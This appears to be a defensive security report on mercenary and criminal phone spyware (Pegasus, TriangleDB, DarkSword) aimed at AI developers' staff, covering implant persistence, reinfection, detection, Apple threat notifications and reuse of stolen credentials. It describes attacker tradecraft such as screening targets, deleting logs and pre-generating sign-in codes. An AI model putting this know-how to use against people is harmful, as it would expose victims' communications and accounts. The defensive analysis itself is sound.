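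The lock screen and the owner's habits also limit collection. If an employee leaves their phone in a locker outside the research area from nine to six, the microphone records only the inside of the locker, and TriangleDB can't copy the keychain until the owner next unlocks the phone. By early evening the attacker has the passwords and the day's messages, and has missed only the conversations in the research area, which the locker protected better than any security software on the phone could.

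Somebody also has to go through what the implant sends. Pegasus sorts the data by type, and speech recognition can turn recordings into searchable text, but deciding whether a remark about a training run is important still takes knowledge of the field. NSO's licences also limit how many phones a customer can infect at the same time and in which countries. Amnesty International found that most customers are not allowed to target phones in the United States, where many of the leading AI developers are. That restriction is a policy rather than a technical limit, and it does not bind a government that builds its own implants.

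An implant can collect only what reaches the phone. It can't copy model weights from a server or code from a work laptop unless someone opens or downloads them on the phone.

NSO's documents offer customers two ways around this. One is to collect from the target's cloud accounts, which may hold years of email and backups, although this works only if the attacker can get into those accounts. The other, which NSO calls "close-circle infection", is to infect the phones of people around a target who has no smartphone or is very careful with one. A researcher who never takes a phone into meetings is still exposed if someone else in the room brings an infected one.

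## How long an implant lasts and what reinfection costs

An infected phone can capture a meeting only if the implant is still running when the meeting starts. That depends largely on when the owner last restarted the phone, because the best-documented recent implants exist only in memory, which a restart clears.

### Why implants moved into memory

Early Pegasus survived restarts. According to Amnesty International's *Forensic Methodology Report* (2021), the 2016 version exploited a flaw in JavaScriptCore, the part of iOS that runs scripts from web pages, both to run its code initially and to run it again each time the phone started. By 2021, Amnesty's examinations of infected iPhones suggested that Pegasus no longer survived restarts.

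Apple makes it hard for an implant to survive a restart by checking software as the phone starts. The first code to run is the Boot ROM, which nobody can change once the chip has left the factory. It starts the next piece of software only if Apple has signed it, that piece checks the one after it, and so on until iOS is running. If an attacker alters any of these pieces, it will fail the check. An implant saved as an ordinary file avoids these checks, but iOS won't run an unapproved program at startup. Pegasus got around this in 2016 by exploiting a flaw in a program that Apple had approved. To do the same today, an attacker needs an extra flaw that works at every startup, and has to find another one whenever Apple fixes it.

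Flaws in the Boot ROM are rare but serious. IntoMobile's *a new unpatchable flaw in apple chips* (2026) describes usbliter8, one such flaw in older iPhones that could help an attacker get past the later checks. The attacker has to connect a cable to the phone, so the flaw is more useful to police who have seized a phone than to a spy in another country.

Staying in memory also makes an implant harder for investigators to recover. An implant that survives restarts has to leave a file in the phone's storage, where an investigator can find and copy it. According to Amnesty International, an investigator could recover one that exists only in memory only by taking full control of the phone without restarting it. The phone may still hold records of which programs ran and when, but those records don't contain the implant's code.

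### Repeated infections of the same phones

Amnesty International found that Pegasus operators often came back to the same phone. On a French journalist's iPhone, the program that prepares a phone for Pegasus ran on 24 May 2020 and again three days later. On a Hungarian journalist's phone, the same two loading programs appeared on 29 August and 3 September 2019. On a Rwandan activist's phone, Pegasus programs appeared on 11 different dates between the end of January and late June 2021.

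The dates alone don't prove that restarts made the new infections necessary, because an operator may have removed the implant and returned later for another reason. The records also have gaps, because iOS logs some programs only when they use the network, and Pegasus deleted some of its own entries. The surviving entries still give a rough idea of how long an infection lasted. On the phone of the Moroccan journalist Omar Radi, one Pegasus program used the network over about two hours and twenty minutes in February 2019, and another did so over nearly 28 hours that September.

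Reinfection can be very quick. In the February attack, someone redirected Radi's phone to an infection server, and a later stage of Pegasus was running 38 seconds after the first trace of that server. A zero-click iMessage attack on the Rwandan activist's phone in June 2021 took about 15 minutes. It began with a burst of notifications and caused two rounds of crashes before it succeeded. An attempt on the same phone in May left no evidence of success, so an operator can't count on every delivery working.

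TriangleDB's operators also had to send a new malicious iMessage after every restart. If the phone wasn't restarted, the implant removed itself after 30 days unless the operators extended that period. Securelist doesn't explain the limit, but the limit would prevent a forgotten implant from staying on a phone until someone found it. The implant's regular messages to its command server included whether the phone installed updates automatically. Since an update restarts the phone, this would help the operators predict when they might lose access.

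### What each delivery risks

Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* puts the cost of the exploit chains used in mercenary spyware at millions of dollars. An attacker can reuse a chain on many phones, so one more delivery costs little in itself. But each delivery could reach someone who can capture the chain and report it. Apple then fixes the flaws on every phone that installs the update, which makes the attacker's other targets harder to reach too.

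This is why operators screen phones first. Triangulation's operators, among other things, checked for signs that someone had removed iOS's built-in restrictions, which researchers often do to examine a phone. Attackers who use websites also screen visitors. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that PARS Defense's DarkSword pages sent visitors who failed the checks to a legitimate site. Some operators also marked each visitor's browser, apparently to avoid attacking the same person twice.

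Screening can't remove all the traces of a delivery. A malicious iMessage has to come from an account, and Triangulation's second check carried a disguised list of 40 sender accounts so it could delete their traces from the phone. Securelist worked out most of the addresses. In the Pegasus cases, the same sender account turned up on three phones between February and June 2021, which suggests that one operator was behind all three attacks. Investigators could then look for that account on other phones. After Amnesty International told Amazon about the servers involved, Amazon shut them down.

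Nobody has published the odds that a delivery exposes an exploit chain, but the cumulative risk grows with each delivery. If each delivery has a chance p of exposing the chain, the chance that at least one of n deliveries does so is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For 52 deliveries, this is about 5% if p is one in a thousand and 41% if p is one in a hundred. The higher figure may be more accurate for an organization that regularly has its staff's phones examined. A vendor that sells the same chain to several governments also risks exposure from all of their deliveries, including the careless ones.

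### How much of the week an attacker can watch

If an employee restarts their phone every Monday morning and the attacker reinfects it every Wednesday morning, the attacker watches the phone for five days in seven, or about 71% of the time, and makes about 52 deliveries a year. In general, if the owner restarts the phone every T days and the attacker takes d days to reinfect it, where d is less than T, the attacker watches it for a fraction 1 − d/T of the time and makes about 365/T deliveries a year.

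| Owner restarts every | Attacker returns after | Share of time watched | Deliveries a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2 days | 93% | 12 |
| 7 days | 2 days | 71% | 52 |
| 3 days | 2 days | 33% | 122 |
| 1 day | 2 hours | 92% | 365 |

The last row assumes an attacker who reacts quickly. Even if the owner restarts the phone every day, this attacker loses little time, but has to risk exposing the exploit chain 365 times a year. The Pegasus records suggest that the attack itself takes minutes, so most of the delay would come from the operator. The operator has to notice that the implant has stopped communicating, decide whether the phone has restarted or run out of battery, and perhaps wait until the owner is asleep.

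The 71% figure also applies only to live surveillance. On Wednesday the attacker can copy the messages, photos and notes that the employee saved on Monday and Tuesday. A weekly restart therefore denies the attacker only what the phone didn't keep from those two days, mainly conversations in the room and a little text from disappearing messages that have already expired.

The timing of a restart also matters. If an employee restarts their phone on Friday evening, the attacker may miss only a quiet weekend. But after a restart just before a sensitive meeting, the attacker has to notice that the implant is gone and deliver the exploit chain again before the meeting ends.

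### DarkSword and the value of a brief visit

Some attackers don't try to keep access to a phone. The DarkSword exploit kit, which infects phones through websites rather than zero-click messages, shows how much data they can take in a short time.

DarkSword used six flaws to take over iPhones running iOS 18.4 to 18.7. Google Threat Intelligence Group found different groups using it to install three different implants.

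| Implant | User and country | What it could take | Keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| GHOSTBLADE | A suspected Russian espionage group, in Ukraine | Keychain, messages, location history, browser cookies, notes, calendar, health data and cryptocurrency wallets | No |
| GHOSTKNIFE | An unidentified group, in Saudi Arabia, through a page that imitated Snapchat | List of signed-in accounts, messages, browser data, location history, screenshots and sound | Yes |
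| GHOSTSABER | Turkish vendor PARS Defense and its customers, in Turkey and Malaysia | List of signed-in accounts, chosen files, app databases and photo thumbnails | Yes |

Only GHOSTBLADE clearly fits the description of hit-and-run theft. Google's researchers don't say how long it takes to steal data, but a rough calculation suggests that minutes are enough for the most useful data. At an upload speed of 20 megabits per second, 1 gigabyte takes just under seven minutes. A keychain, a browser's cookies and years of text messages are each far smaller than a gigabyte. A 50-gigabyte photo library would take more than five and a half hours.

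A quick theft misses later conversations, so an attacker who wants to hear next month's discussions about a training run needs an implant on the phone then. An attacker can learn some of the owner's habits without weeks of watching, because the phone has already recorded them. GHOSTBLADE took the location history, the calendar and records of who the owner had been in contact with. An attacker could use these to work out when a researcher is usually at the office and who they see most often.

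Stolen data loses value at different speeds. A password may stop working the next day, or may never have worked away from the phone. Three years of messages about who works on what stays useful for much longer. An attacker who mainly wants that history may get better value from delivering the implant once than from delivering it 52 times.

Sekoia's *Poisoned Source* (2026) describes a more recent campaign of the same kind, the Russian website attacks that Antoniuk covered in November. According to the anoni.net community's summary, *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* (2026), the attackers took browser cookies or full device data from iPhones, and Chrome data and Wi-Fi passwords from Android phones. They left nothing installed. Antoniuk reports that they also set up fake copies of two high-profile websites, one for a luxury hotel near several British government buildings.

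### Restarts and updates

The US National Security Agency has advised people to turn their phones off and on every week. A restart is free, needs no technical skill and removes an implant that exists only in memory. But it doesn't repair the flaw that let the attacker in or recover data that has already left the phone. It also wipes the memory that an investigator would want to examine.

Recent iPhones and many Android phones restart automatically if nobody unlocks them for about three days. This helps protect a lost or seized phone, because after a restart much of its data can't be decrypted without the owner's passcode. It makes little difference to a phone in daily use, because each unlock resets the countdown.

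Updates do more, because they fix the flaws. Three of DarkSword's six flaws already had fixes when Google's researchers saw attackers using them, so the chain should have failed on a fully updated iPhone. The suspected Russian group was still using it in March 2026, after Apple had fixed all six. The campaign that Sekoia uncovered also relied entirely on old flaws. Apple had fixed the last of the listed flaws in February 2026, about six months before the attackers broke into a Ukrainian web analytics service to spread their code. However, the anoni.net summary reports no sign that Apple had fixed one of the flaws for old phones on iOS 16.7.

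An exposed exploit therefore becomes cheap but remains useful against anyone who hasn't updated. DarkSword has leaked, according to *first public kernel memory corruption*, a blog post by the security research team Calif. If a company's staff update promptly, attackers have to use flaws that Apple doesn't know about, and those cost millions.

Some attackers can afford exploits that work on fully updated phones. In 2021, Amnesty International found that Pegasus had infected a fully updated iPhone 12. *About the security content of iOS 26.3 and iPadOS 26.3* describes a report that attackers may have used one of the DarkSword flaws against "specific targeted individuals" before a fix existed. A researcher at a frontier AI developer could plausibly be such a target, so prompt updates will keep out thieves and leaked kits more reliably than they keep out a foreign intelligence service.

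### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode is an optional iPhone setting that turns off features attackers often exploit. It blocks most attachments in Apple's Messages app, link previews, some web technologies, and FaceTime calls from people the owner hasn't recently called. heise online's *Apple* reports that some spyware products don't activate if they detect it, perhaps because their makers don't want to risk failing against a careful target. Securelist, answering a reader's question, wrote that Lockdown Mode can help against the Triangulation attack.

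Lockdown Mode has a good record. MacTrast's *iPhones in Lockdown Mode Have Never Been Hacked* (2026) quotes Apple as saying in March that it knew of no successful mercenary spyware attack on a device with the setting on. Apple has an interest in saying so, but Donncha Ó Cearbhaill, who runs Amnesty International's security lab and has no product to defend, said he and his colleagues had seen no evidence of one either. Still, investigators see only some attacks and few people use the setting, so a rare failure would take a long time to show up.

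In early November 2026, Calif posted a video that appears to show a hacked iPhone 18 Pro with Lockdown Mode on. Adorno (2026), in *Hackers Jailbreak iPhone In Lockdown Mode*, seems to overstate the evidence by calling the video the first confirmation that attackers can get past the setting. Calif published no technical details, and the anoni.net summary passes on a warning that such videos are easy to fake or stage. The attack shown was also not zero-click, because the user accepts a malicious PDF sent over AirDrop, Apple's tool for sharing files between nearby devices.

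The video also shows the hack still in place after the user updates the phone to iOS 27.2, which may matter more for how long an implant can last. An update includes a restart, so if the video is genuine, Calif has found a way to survive a restart on a very recent iPhone. A spyware vendor with a similar method could avoid most of the cost of reinfection.

Lockdown Mode's block on attachments applies to Apple's Messages app, while other companies decide which files their own chat apps process. The setting is off by default, and a company can encourage staff to turn it on but can't easily require it on phones it doesn't manage. Some people will turn it off when a website or a family video call stops working.

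### Memory protection

Most exploit chains depend on memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Memory Integrity Enforcement, which Apple introduced with the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air, makes these errors much harder to exploit. The phone gives each small block of memory a secret tag, and a program can use the block only if it presents the matching tag. Neighboring blocks have different tags, so a write that runs past the end of one block fails. The phone also changes a block's tag when it reuses the memory, so an attacker can't use an old reference to it. When the tags don't match, the phone shuts down the app and logs the event. The tags are four bits long, so a blind guess is right about one time in 16, but each wrong guess causes a crash that someone might notice.

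Apple says its own attack team tried to rebuild real exploit chains on protected phones, replacing broken steps with new flaws, and couldn't get any of them to work. It shows results for six of these chains. The test was demanding, but Apple ran it on its own product. *New Security Features and Low-Level Extraction of iOS 26* provides more independent support. It was published by ElcomSoft, which sells tools for copying data from phones and so would benefit if the protection failed. ElcomSoft says its extraction software works on older Apple chips but not on the current ones, and names Memory Integrity Enforcement as the most important change.

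Apple admits that the protection can miss some errors, such as those confined to a single block of memory, though it considers usable errors of this kind extremely rare. Attackers have also designed around Apple's defenses before. DarkSword's developers wrote everything in JavaScript, which meant they didn't have to defeat a separate protection against running unapproved code.

Researchers got past Memory Integrity Enforcement in less than a year. Calif found two flaws on 25 April 2026 with help from Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic, and by 1 May had a working exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of a protected Mac. The exploit works only for someone who can already run programs on the machine, so it could serve as the last part of a remote attack, but the attacker would need another way in. In October, iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with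 iOS update* reported that researchers had got past the protection on an iPhone and that Apple had responded with an update.

Those six days suggest that reinfection could become cheaper. Operators ration their deliveries because a lost exploit chain is expensive to replace. If AI lets a small team find new flaws in a week, operators can lose chains more often, and weekly restarts will hinder them less. Calif's work still needed experts alongside the model, and Apple can use the same kind of model to find flaws first. So far the protection has made attacks harder on the phones that have it, but many employees will carry older phones without it for years.

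## Whether the organization finds out

The easier it becomes to reinfect an employee's phone, the more the company depends on noticing the hack. Hacks are much harder to notice on a phone than on a work laptop.

### Why phones are hard to inspect

On a managed laptop, security software runs with special privileges. It receives a record whenever a program starts, opens a file or connects to a server, so it can raise an alert if an image viewer reads the password store.

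An iPhone gives security software no such privileges. A security app runs in the same kind of sandbox as a game, so it can't see that something else is reading the owner's chats. An attacker with a full exploit chain has escaped the sandbox and can see much more of the phone than the defender can. Ordinary Android apps work under similar limits.

Device management doesn't fill this gap, because it enforces settings and can't detect when someone exploits a flaw in the code that decodes images. An implant with control of the kernel could also falsify what the phone reports to the management system. On an employee's own phone, the company often manages only the work apps and sees even less.

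An implant that runs only in memory leaves mostly indirect evidence, such as a crash report or a folder modified at an odd hour. Attackers can delete some of this evidence. TriangleDB's operators, for example, removed logs from infected phones.

### Traces that give an infection away

An implant has to send out what it collects, and an organization that monitors its network may notice the traffic. Kaspersky discovered the infections among its own staff this way. Encryption hides the contents of the traffic, but an analyst can still see which servers a phone contacts, when, and how much it sends. If the phone uses a mobile network, the organization sees none of this. Even on the organization's own network, the amount of data may not stand out, since a compressed three-hour recording is about the size of three photos.

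Blocking suspicious websites also has limits. *Half-Click Attacks* (Parker, 2026) describes an attack iVerify recorded in which an Instagram ad delivered a variant of DarkSword while the user was scrolling. Few companies would think to block Instagram on employees' own phones.

Crashes are another clue, because exploits that corrupt memory often fail, and a failed attempt can crash the program under attack. The phone then saves a record of which program crashed, what it was doing and which memory address it was trying to access. Nearly all crashes come from ordinary bugs, but analysts take an interest when corrupted memory crashes a program that handles messages from strangers. Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement should produce more of these records, since it logs the memory errors it catches. An exploit that works the first time may not cause a crash.

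To examine an iPhone more thoroughly, investigators usually ask for an encrypted backup and a sysdiagnose, an archive of logs the phone can produce for troubleshooting. The backup contains the message database and a list of files with the times they last changed. Free software, such as Amnesty International's Mobile Verification Toolkit, arranges these records on a timeline and searches them for traces of known spyware, such as program names and server addresses. A match can be strong evidence of an infection, but a clean result is much weaker evidence that there was none, because the attacker may have used an unknown tool or the phone may have discarded the relevant logs.

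These examinations take time and expertise, so investigators usually need a reason to choose a particular phone. That reason is often a warning from Apple.

### Apple's threat notifications

Apple has sent threat notifications several times a year since 2021, to users in more than 150 countries in total. The warning appears on the iPhone's lock screen and in its settings, and Apple also sends an email and puts a banner on the user's account page. Apple says it has high confidence that someone has individually targeted the user, but that it can never be certain. It doesn't name the attacker, and it won't explain what prompted a warning because attackers could use this to avoid detection.

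Apple sent a new round of threat notifications in late October 2026. Smalley (2026), in *Apple warns users in 99 countries of mercenary spyware*, took the figure of 99 from a notice posted by the threat researcher Costin Raiu. TechSpot's *Apple is warning iPhone users in 110 countries about mercenary spyware* (2026) gives 110 for the same round and says that Apple confirmed it. TechSpot probably confused this round with the previous one, in August, for which Citizen Lab's *‘Unprecedented’ Number of Apple Users Received Recent Spyware Alert* (2026) and TechRepublic's *Apple Warns Users in 110 Countries of Mercenary Spyware* (2026) both give 110 countries. A round in April 2024 reached 92 countries, according to Amnesty International's *Apple threat notifications* (2024).

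A notification is good evidence that someone tried to hack the phone. It doesn't establish whether they succeeded or who they were, as Bennani and Barrueto (2026) explain in *Apple threat notifications and spyware*, written for the helpline of the digital rights group Access Now. Amnesty International says that only a forensic analysis can confirm an infection, and even that may be inconclusive. Raiu checked several of the October notices and said he had so far seen no signs of compromise in the logs that could show who was responsible. One recipient, the journalist Ragıp Soylu, said it was his third notification of the year.

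Another problem for employers is that Apple warns the user, not the company. Apple emails the addresses linked to the employee's Apple Account, which on a personal phone will often be private ones. The company finds out only if the employee reports the warning, and some employees will mistake it for a scam or feel embarrassed by it. A company can reduce this risk by telling staff in advance whom to contact. Employees can check that a warning is genuine by signing in to their Apple Account, where a real one appears at the top of the page.

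### What iVerify's scans found in 2026

Many infected phones may never trigger a notification. *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware* (Smalley, 2026) and *Spyware attacks trend toward hitting just about anyone* (Starks, 2026) cover results that iVerify published in November 2026 from its own scans. The company found 1.07 infections per 1,000 consumer iPhone scans made with its free check, and 0.7 per 1,000 enterprise scans. It attributed the lower enterprise rate to enforced updates, detection software on the phones and network security.

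About three in four detections involved criminals, who used the Coruna and DarkSword kits to steal passwords and cryptocurrency. The rest involved mercenary spyware such as Pegasus. None of the people whose phones iVerify found infected with Coruna or DarkSword had received an Apple notification.

iVerify suggested that Apple may be too focused on governments and well-known spyware vendors. But Apple intends its notifications for people whom someone has individually targeted, and a criminal who infects whoever happens to load an ad isn't choosing victims individually. In either case, an employee shouldn't take the absence of a notification as a sign that their phone is clean.

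The infection rates depend heavily on who gets scanned. In December 2024, iVerify reported Pegasus on 2.5 of every 1,000 devices scanned. By February 2025, iVerify had found 11 Pegasus infections on 18,000 devices, or about 0.6 per 1,000, according to the security company Moonlock. If mercenary spyware made up a quarter of consumer detections in 2026, its rate was about 0.27 per 1,000, roughly a ninth of the 2024 rate. Pegasus probably didn't become that much rarer in two years. Many of the people scanned in 2024 had reasons to suspect spyware, and the number of consumers using the free check has since quadrupled.

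Rocky Cole, iVerify's co-founder, said the company had scanned hundreds of thousands of consumer devices but declined to give the exact number. The rate per scan can also differ from the rate per phone if some people scan repeatedly. At such low rates, a test that wrongly flagged one clean phone in 1,000 would produce about as many false alarms as there were real infections.

The true share of infections that come from criminals could also be lower than three in four. Researchers have published detailed analyses of Coruna and DarkSword, so a scanner can look for their known traces, but a government's private implant may leave nothing that the scanner recognizes.

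iVerify has an obvious interest in these findings. In iVerify's *Apple’s spyware warning highlights the need for robust mobile protection*, the company argues that users don't have to settle for Apple's warnings because spyware can be detected in real time, and it sells software to do so. Cole also estimates that an average Fortune 500 company has about 65 infections a year, which would fit the enterprise rate if such a company ran about 93,000 scans.

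By the same arithmetic, an AI developer that scanned 5,000 phones once would expect to find three or four infections, perhaps one of them from mercenary spyware. This estimate is rough because foreign governments have more reason to target AI researchers than the staff of an average company. Still, it suggests that most of the infections a security team finds will come from thieves looking for passwords to sell, and that the team will have to work out which of the few others involves a spy.

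### The NICKNAME dispute

In June 2025, iVerify reported rare iPhone crashes, some on phones of people linked to AI companies. These crashes show how hard it can be to tell whether a hack took place. They involve a feature that lets iPhone owners share a name, photo and wallpaper with their contacts. When someone changes theirs, other people's phones receive a "nickname update", which a program called imagent processes.

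iVerify's *What’s in a (Nick)name* describes a flaw in this process, which the company named NICKNAME. One part of imagent could change a list of updates while another part was still reading it. If updates arrived in quick succession, the program might try to use memory that it had already released, and crash. A skilled attacker can sometimes turn such an error into a first foothold, and here the owner wouldn't have to tap anything. Apple fixed the flaw in iOS 18.3 by making the program send out a fixed copy of the list.

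iVerify found the crashes in data from nearly 50,000 devices, collected between April 2024 and January 2025. They made up 0.0016% of the crash-related files in the detailed results, or one in 62,500, although the summary puts the figure below 0.001%. iVerify's suspicions rested on more than their rarity:

- The crashes appeared only on phones of people at high risk of attack, whose organizations had described credible earlier attacks on their members.
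- A senior European Union government official received an Apple threat notification about 30 days after a crash.
- On one phone, several folders for message attachments changed about 20 seconds after the crash, and investigators later found them empty. Similar changes took place about 80 days later. Spyware operators have cleaned up after themselves in this way before.

iVerify concluded with "moderate confidence" that someone had tried to exploit these phones and had succeeded on at least one. It acknowledged that an owner who deleted many messages at once could also have emptied the folders. It couldn't establish exactly what triggered the crashes. In its tests, it managed to send a nickname update only between people who had already been in contact, an obstacle that a stranger would have to get around. It also reached the phones too late to collect data that might have revealed the rest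 of an exploit chain.

Press reports differ on what iVerify found on the six phones. Axios' *Researchers uncover possible iPhone spyware campaign inside U.S* reported unusual crashes on three of them. SecurityWeek's *iMessage Zero-Click Attacks Suspected in Targeting of High-Value Individuals* reported traces of the flaw on four and "clear signs" of exploitation on the other two. iVerify's technical report gives no total and documents the emptied folders on only one phone.

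Apple accepts that the flaw existed but denies that anyone used it in an attack. Ivan Krstić, its head of security engineering, said that data from Apple's own devices pointed to a conventional software bug and that iVerify hadn't provided meaningful technical evidence. Apple can draw on data from far more iPhones than iVerify can. If the same crashes were turning up on ordinary people's phones, iVerify's argument based on who was affected would fail. But Krstić gave no figures in his statement, and Apple has a reputation to protect. NowSecure (2025), another mobile security company, reviewed iVerify's technical details and found the analysis credible, but it had no new evidence from the phones.

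The pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. If the bug struck phones at random and a tenth of the phones in iVerify's data belonged to high-risk people, the chance that four affected phones would all belong to such people would be 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. If half did, the chance would be one in 16, but iVerify says that the overwhelming majority of its users are ordinary consumers and employees.

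However, a conventional bug of this kind would be more likely to affect campaign workers or executives with thousands of contacts, because it needs several updates to arrive almost at once. "High-risk" is also loosely defined, since iVerify includes people at technology companies in that category but also counts technology company employees among its ordinary users. The official's notification is harder to explain away, though Apple may have sent it because of a different attack. An attack on at least some of the phones seems plausible, but the public evidence doesn't settle whether one happened.

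The evidence of a link to AI companies is even weaker. iVerify's blog post refers to AI companies, Axios to a single one, and the technical report only to technology companies. Hackread's *NICKNAME* describes some targets as AI executives. According to SecurityWeek, Chinese state-sponsored hackers had previously targeted all the victims. That makes another attempt plausible but doesn't show who was behind this one. No public account identifies the phone with the emptied folders as belonging to someone in AI. The case is therefore some evidence that spies have tried to hack the phones of AI staff with zero-click exploits, but it doesn't prove that they tried, got in or took anything.

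### What to do after a late discovery

A security team with evidence like this has to act before it knows whether the attack succeeded. Restarting the phone to remove an implant also destroys evidence, so the team can instead give the employee a new phone and keep the old one away from conversations until an investigator has copied its logs. The new phone needs the latest updates, and Lockdown Mode is a sensible precaution, since the attacker may still know the employee's phone number and can try again.

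The attacker keeps whatever the implant has already copied, so the company should replace every secret the phone held or displayed while it may have been infected, without waiting to find out which ones would work on another device.

| Secret | How to replace it |
|---|---|
| Passwords, including those in a password manager | Change them from a different, clean device |
| Session tokens | Sign the employee out of every service, because a new password doesn't always end old sessions |
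| Keys that an app uses to generate one-time codes | Set up the app again so that each service issues a new key |
| Passkeys stored on the phone | Remove them from each account and create new ones |
| Certificates for company Wi-Fi, email or remote access | Revoke them and issue new ones |
| Recovery codes and access keys in notes, photos or chats | Search for them, cancel them and issue new ones |

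The order matters because an attacker may also get any new password an employee sets on the infected phone. The last row is the easiest to overlook, because a colleague may have sent the employee an access key in a chat two years ago and both may have forgotten it.

The security team also needs to check whether anyone has used the secrets, which requires a likely date of infection. In the European official's case, the notification came about a month after the crash. An attacker with a working password could have done a lot in that time, and by default TriangleDB would have removed itself by then. If the team can't date the infection, it has to search all its sign-in records.

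The company can't do anything similar about conversations. It can reconstruct which meetings the employee attended and whom they wrote to, and assume that the attacker knows what people said. It can make some of that information out of date, for example by moving a launch or changing a negotiating position. But a training method that works will keep working for whoever overheard it, and the company can't stop using it without hurting itself.

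Other people's secrets may also have been on the phone. Radwan Mortada, a Lebanese journalist who received one of the October notifications, said he was worried about his sources' safety as well as his own. In a company, a colleague might have confided in the phone's owner about debts or a plan to resign. The company can warn that colleague that someone may try to exploit what they said, but only if the phone's owner is willing to tell the security team about the conversation.

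## Whether secrets taken from a phone can be used to sign in

A company that discovers an infected phone late has to replace every secret the phone held, though some may have been useless to the attacker. How useful each secret was depends on whether an implant can copy it, whether the copy works on another machine, when it expires and what else blocks its use.

### Copying a secret or using it on the phone

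NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the current US standard for sign-in, lists copying a secret as a separate threat from using it on the victim's device. An attacker who takes a key out of a phone's storage can use it anywhere. If the key can't leave the phone, malicious code on the phone may still be able to use it for the attacker.

A copied secret keeps working until someone cancels it, even if the owner restarts the phone or throws it away. An attacker who can use a secret only on the phone loses access to it when the implant stops running, so restarts are more useful against this kind of access than against the theft of stored messages.

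However, an attacker who uses the secrets on the phone itself is harder to spot. If someone in another country signs in with a stolen password, the log shows an unfamiliar computer on an unfamiliar network, and the company can ask for more proof or raise an alert. A request from the employee's own phone on the office Wi-Fi looks normal in both respects.

### Passwords and one-time codes

Passwords are the easiest secrets to reuse. An implant can copy them from the keychain, and they work until they are changed. NIST forbids services from forcing regular password changes and requires a change only when there is evidence of compromise. The rule is sensible because regular changes tend to produce weaker passwords, but it means that a password copied by an undetected implant can stay valid for years. NIST also requires at least 15 characters when a password is the only proof of identity, which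 makes the password harder to guess but doesn't stop someone who has a copy.

As iVerify argues, a second authentication factor adds less protection when it is on the same phone as the password. NIST allows a code to arrive on the device used to sign in. The device must not leak information between the sign-in channel and the channel delivering the code without the user's participation, and an implant breaks that condition.

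A texted code works once and expires within minutes, but an attacker who reads messages as they arrive has plenty of time to use it. SMEX's *Rotten Apple* (2026) describes a phishing campaign against civil society in Lebanon in which attackers intercepted codes live and sometimes took over an account completely within about 30 seconds of the victim submitting a password. Those attackers had to trick the victim into entering the code on a fake page, whereas an implant can read it on the phone.

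Texted codes are the only method that NIST currently classes as "restricted". An organization that uses them has to accept the risk, offer people an alternative and plan for when the standard no longer allows them.

An app that generates codes works differently. When the user sets it up, the app and the service agree on a secret key, called the seed. Each then computes the code from the seed and the current time, which they usually count in steps of 30 seconds:

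code = six digits derived from f(seed, time step)

The function f is one-way, so seeing a code doesn't reveal the seed. An attacker who copies a code can use it once, before it expires, but one who copies the seed can generate every future code on their own computer until the service issues a new seed. Without either, an attacker has to guess. NIST caps consecutive failed attempts at 100, so the chance of guessing a six-digit code is at most about one in 10,000.

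Whether an implant can copy the seed depends on how the app stores it. Some apps back up their seeds to a cloud account so that people who lose a phone can still get into their accounts. If the app can export a seed for backup, an attacker with full control of the phone may be able to take it too, or may find it in the cloud account.

### QuaDream's codes for future dates

An attacker may not need the seed if they can make the phone produce codes in advance. Citizen Lab found that QuaDream's iPhone spyware could generate iCloud sign-in codes for any date the operator chose. It suspected that operators used this to collect codes for future dates so they could keep copying the owner's data directly from iCloud.

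Microsoft's *DEV-0196* analyzes the same spyware, which Microsoft calls KingsPawn. The report's list of functions, as reproduced in Synack README's *Israeli spyware revealed, a doozy of a Patch Tuesday and ransomware fallout*, also includes generating iCloud codes and reading the keychain. Microsoft supplied the samples that Citizen Lab examined, so the two analyses confirm each other's reading of the software but don't show that the code-generating function was common. Citizen Lab's explanation of that function's purpose is plausible, since a code for a future date is of little use while the implant can get a current one.

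An operator with a copied password and a stock of future codes could sign in to the account even after a restart had removed the implant. Changing the password from a clean device should prevent this, because the codes work only with the current password. The 30-second lifetime of the codes wouldn't help, because the operator could use each one during the 30 seconds when it was valid.

### Push approvals

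Push approval gives an attacker little to copy from the phone, but it relies on the owner being in control of the phone. An attacker who controls the phone and has started a sign-in on another device may be able to approve it from the phone, even under NIST's rule that the user must transfer a code between the two devices.

A fingerprint, face or PIN check before each approval makes this harder, and the owner may notice a request they didn't expect. Even so, push approval is a poor defense against an implant, because the second proof depends on the phone being trustworthy. A device check still helps by refusing the sign-in if the attacker started it on an unregistered computer.

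### Session tokens

A stolen session token lets an attacker skip the sign-in steps, because the owner has already completed them. A security key protects the sign-in but not the token that the service issues afterwards. Browsers and apps have to store their tokens on the phone. The DarkSword implant GHOSTBLADE took browser cookies, where websites usually keep session tokens.

Tokens do expire. NIST recommends that sessions last no more than 30 days at the lowest of its three sign-in assurance levels and 24 hours at the middle level, and it requires a limit of 12 hours at the highest. A token stolen at a random moment in a 24-hour session has 12 hours left on average. NIST also recommends ending middle-level sessions after an hour of inactivity, but this does little against an attacker, whose own activity resets the timer.

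Phone apps often stay signed in for much longer because they use access tokens and refresh tokens, which let an app obtain new access without asking the user. NIST warns that these tokens may remain valid long after the original session has ended. Short lifetimes help only once the infection is over, because a running implant can copy the next token as soon as the owner signs in again.

A better defense is to tie the token to the device. With an emerging standard called device bound session credentials, the browser has to prove it holds a cryptographic key as well as the token. If that key is in protected hardware, a copied token won't work on any other machine, but the attacker can still use the session on the phone.

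Many companies have a central sign-in page that opens dozens of apps. A token for that page is especially valuable because it may open new apps without another sign-in. Each app also keeps its own session, so ending the central session doesn't necessarily end the sessions in the apps.

### The claim that Pegasus copied cloud tokens

In July 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that NSO was offering customers access to their targets' cloud accounts. According to the claims quoted by Gizmodo Australia, Pegasus would copy the authentication keys for services such as Google Drive, Facebook Messenger and iCloud from an infected phone to a server, which could then download the owner's data by itself. This access would continue even after Pegasus was gone from the phone, according to the documents behind the report. One of them was a pitch prepared for the government of Uganda.

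According to iPhone in Canada's *Israeli Tech Firm NSO Group’s Tool Harvests Targeted iCloud Data*, the technique reportedly didn't trigger a second sign-in step or a warning email. That fits the description of copied tokens, because a service that accepts a copied token treats the attacker's server as a device that has already signed in.

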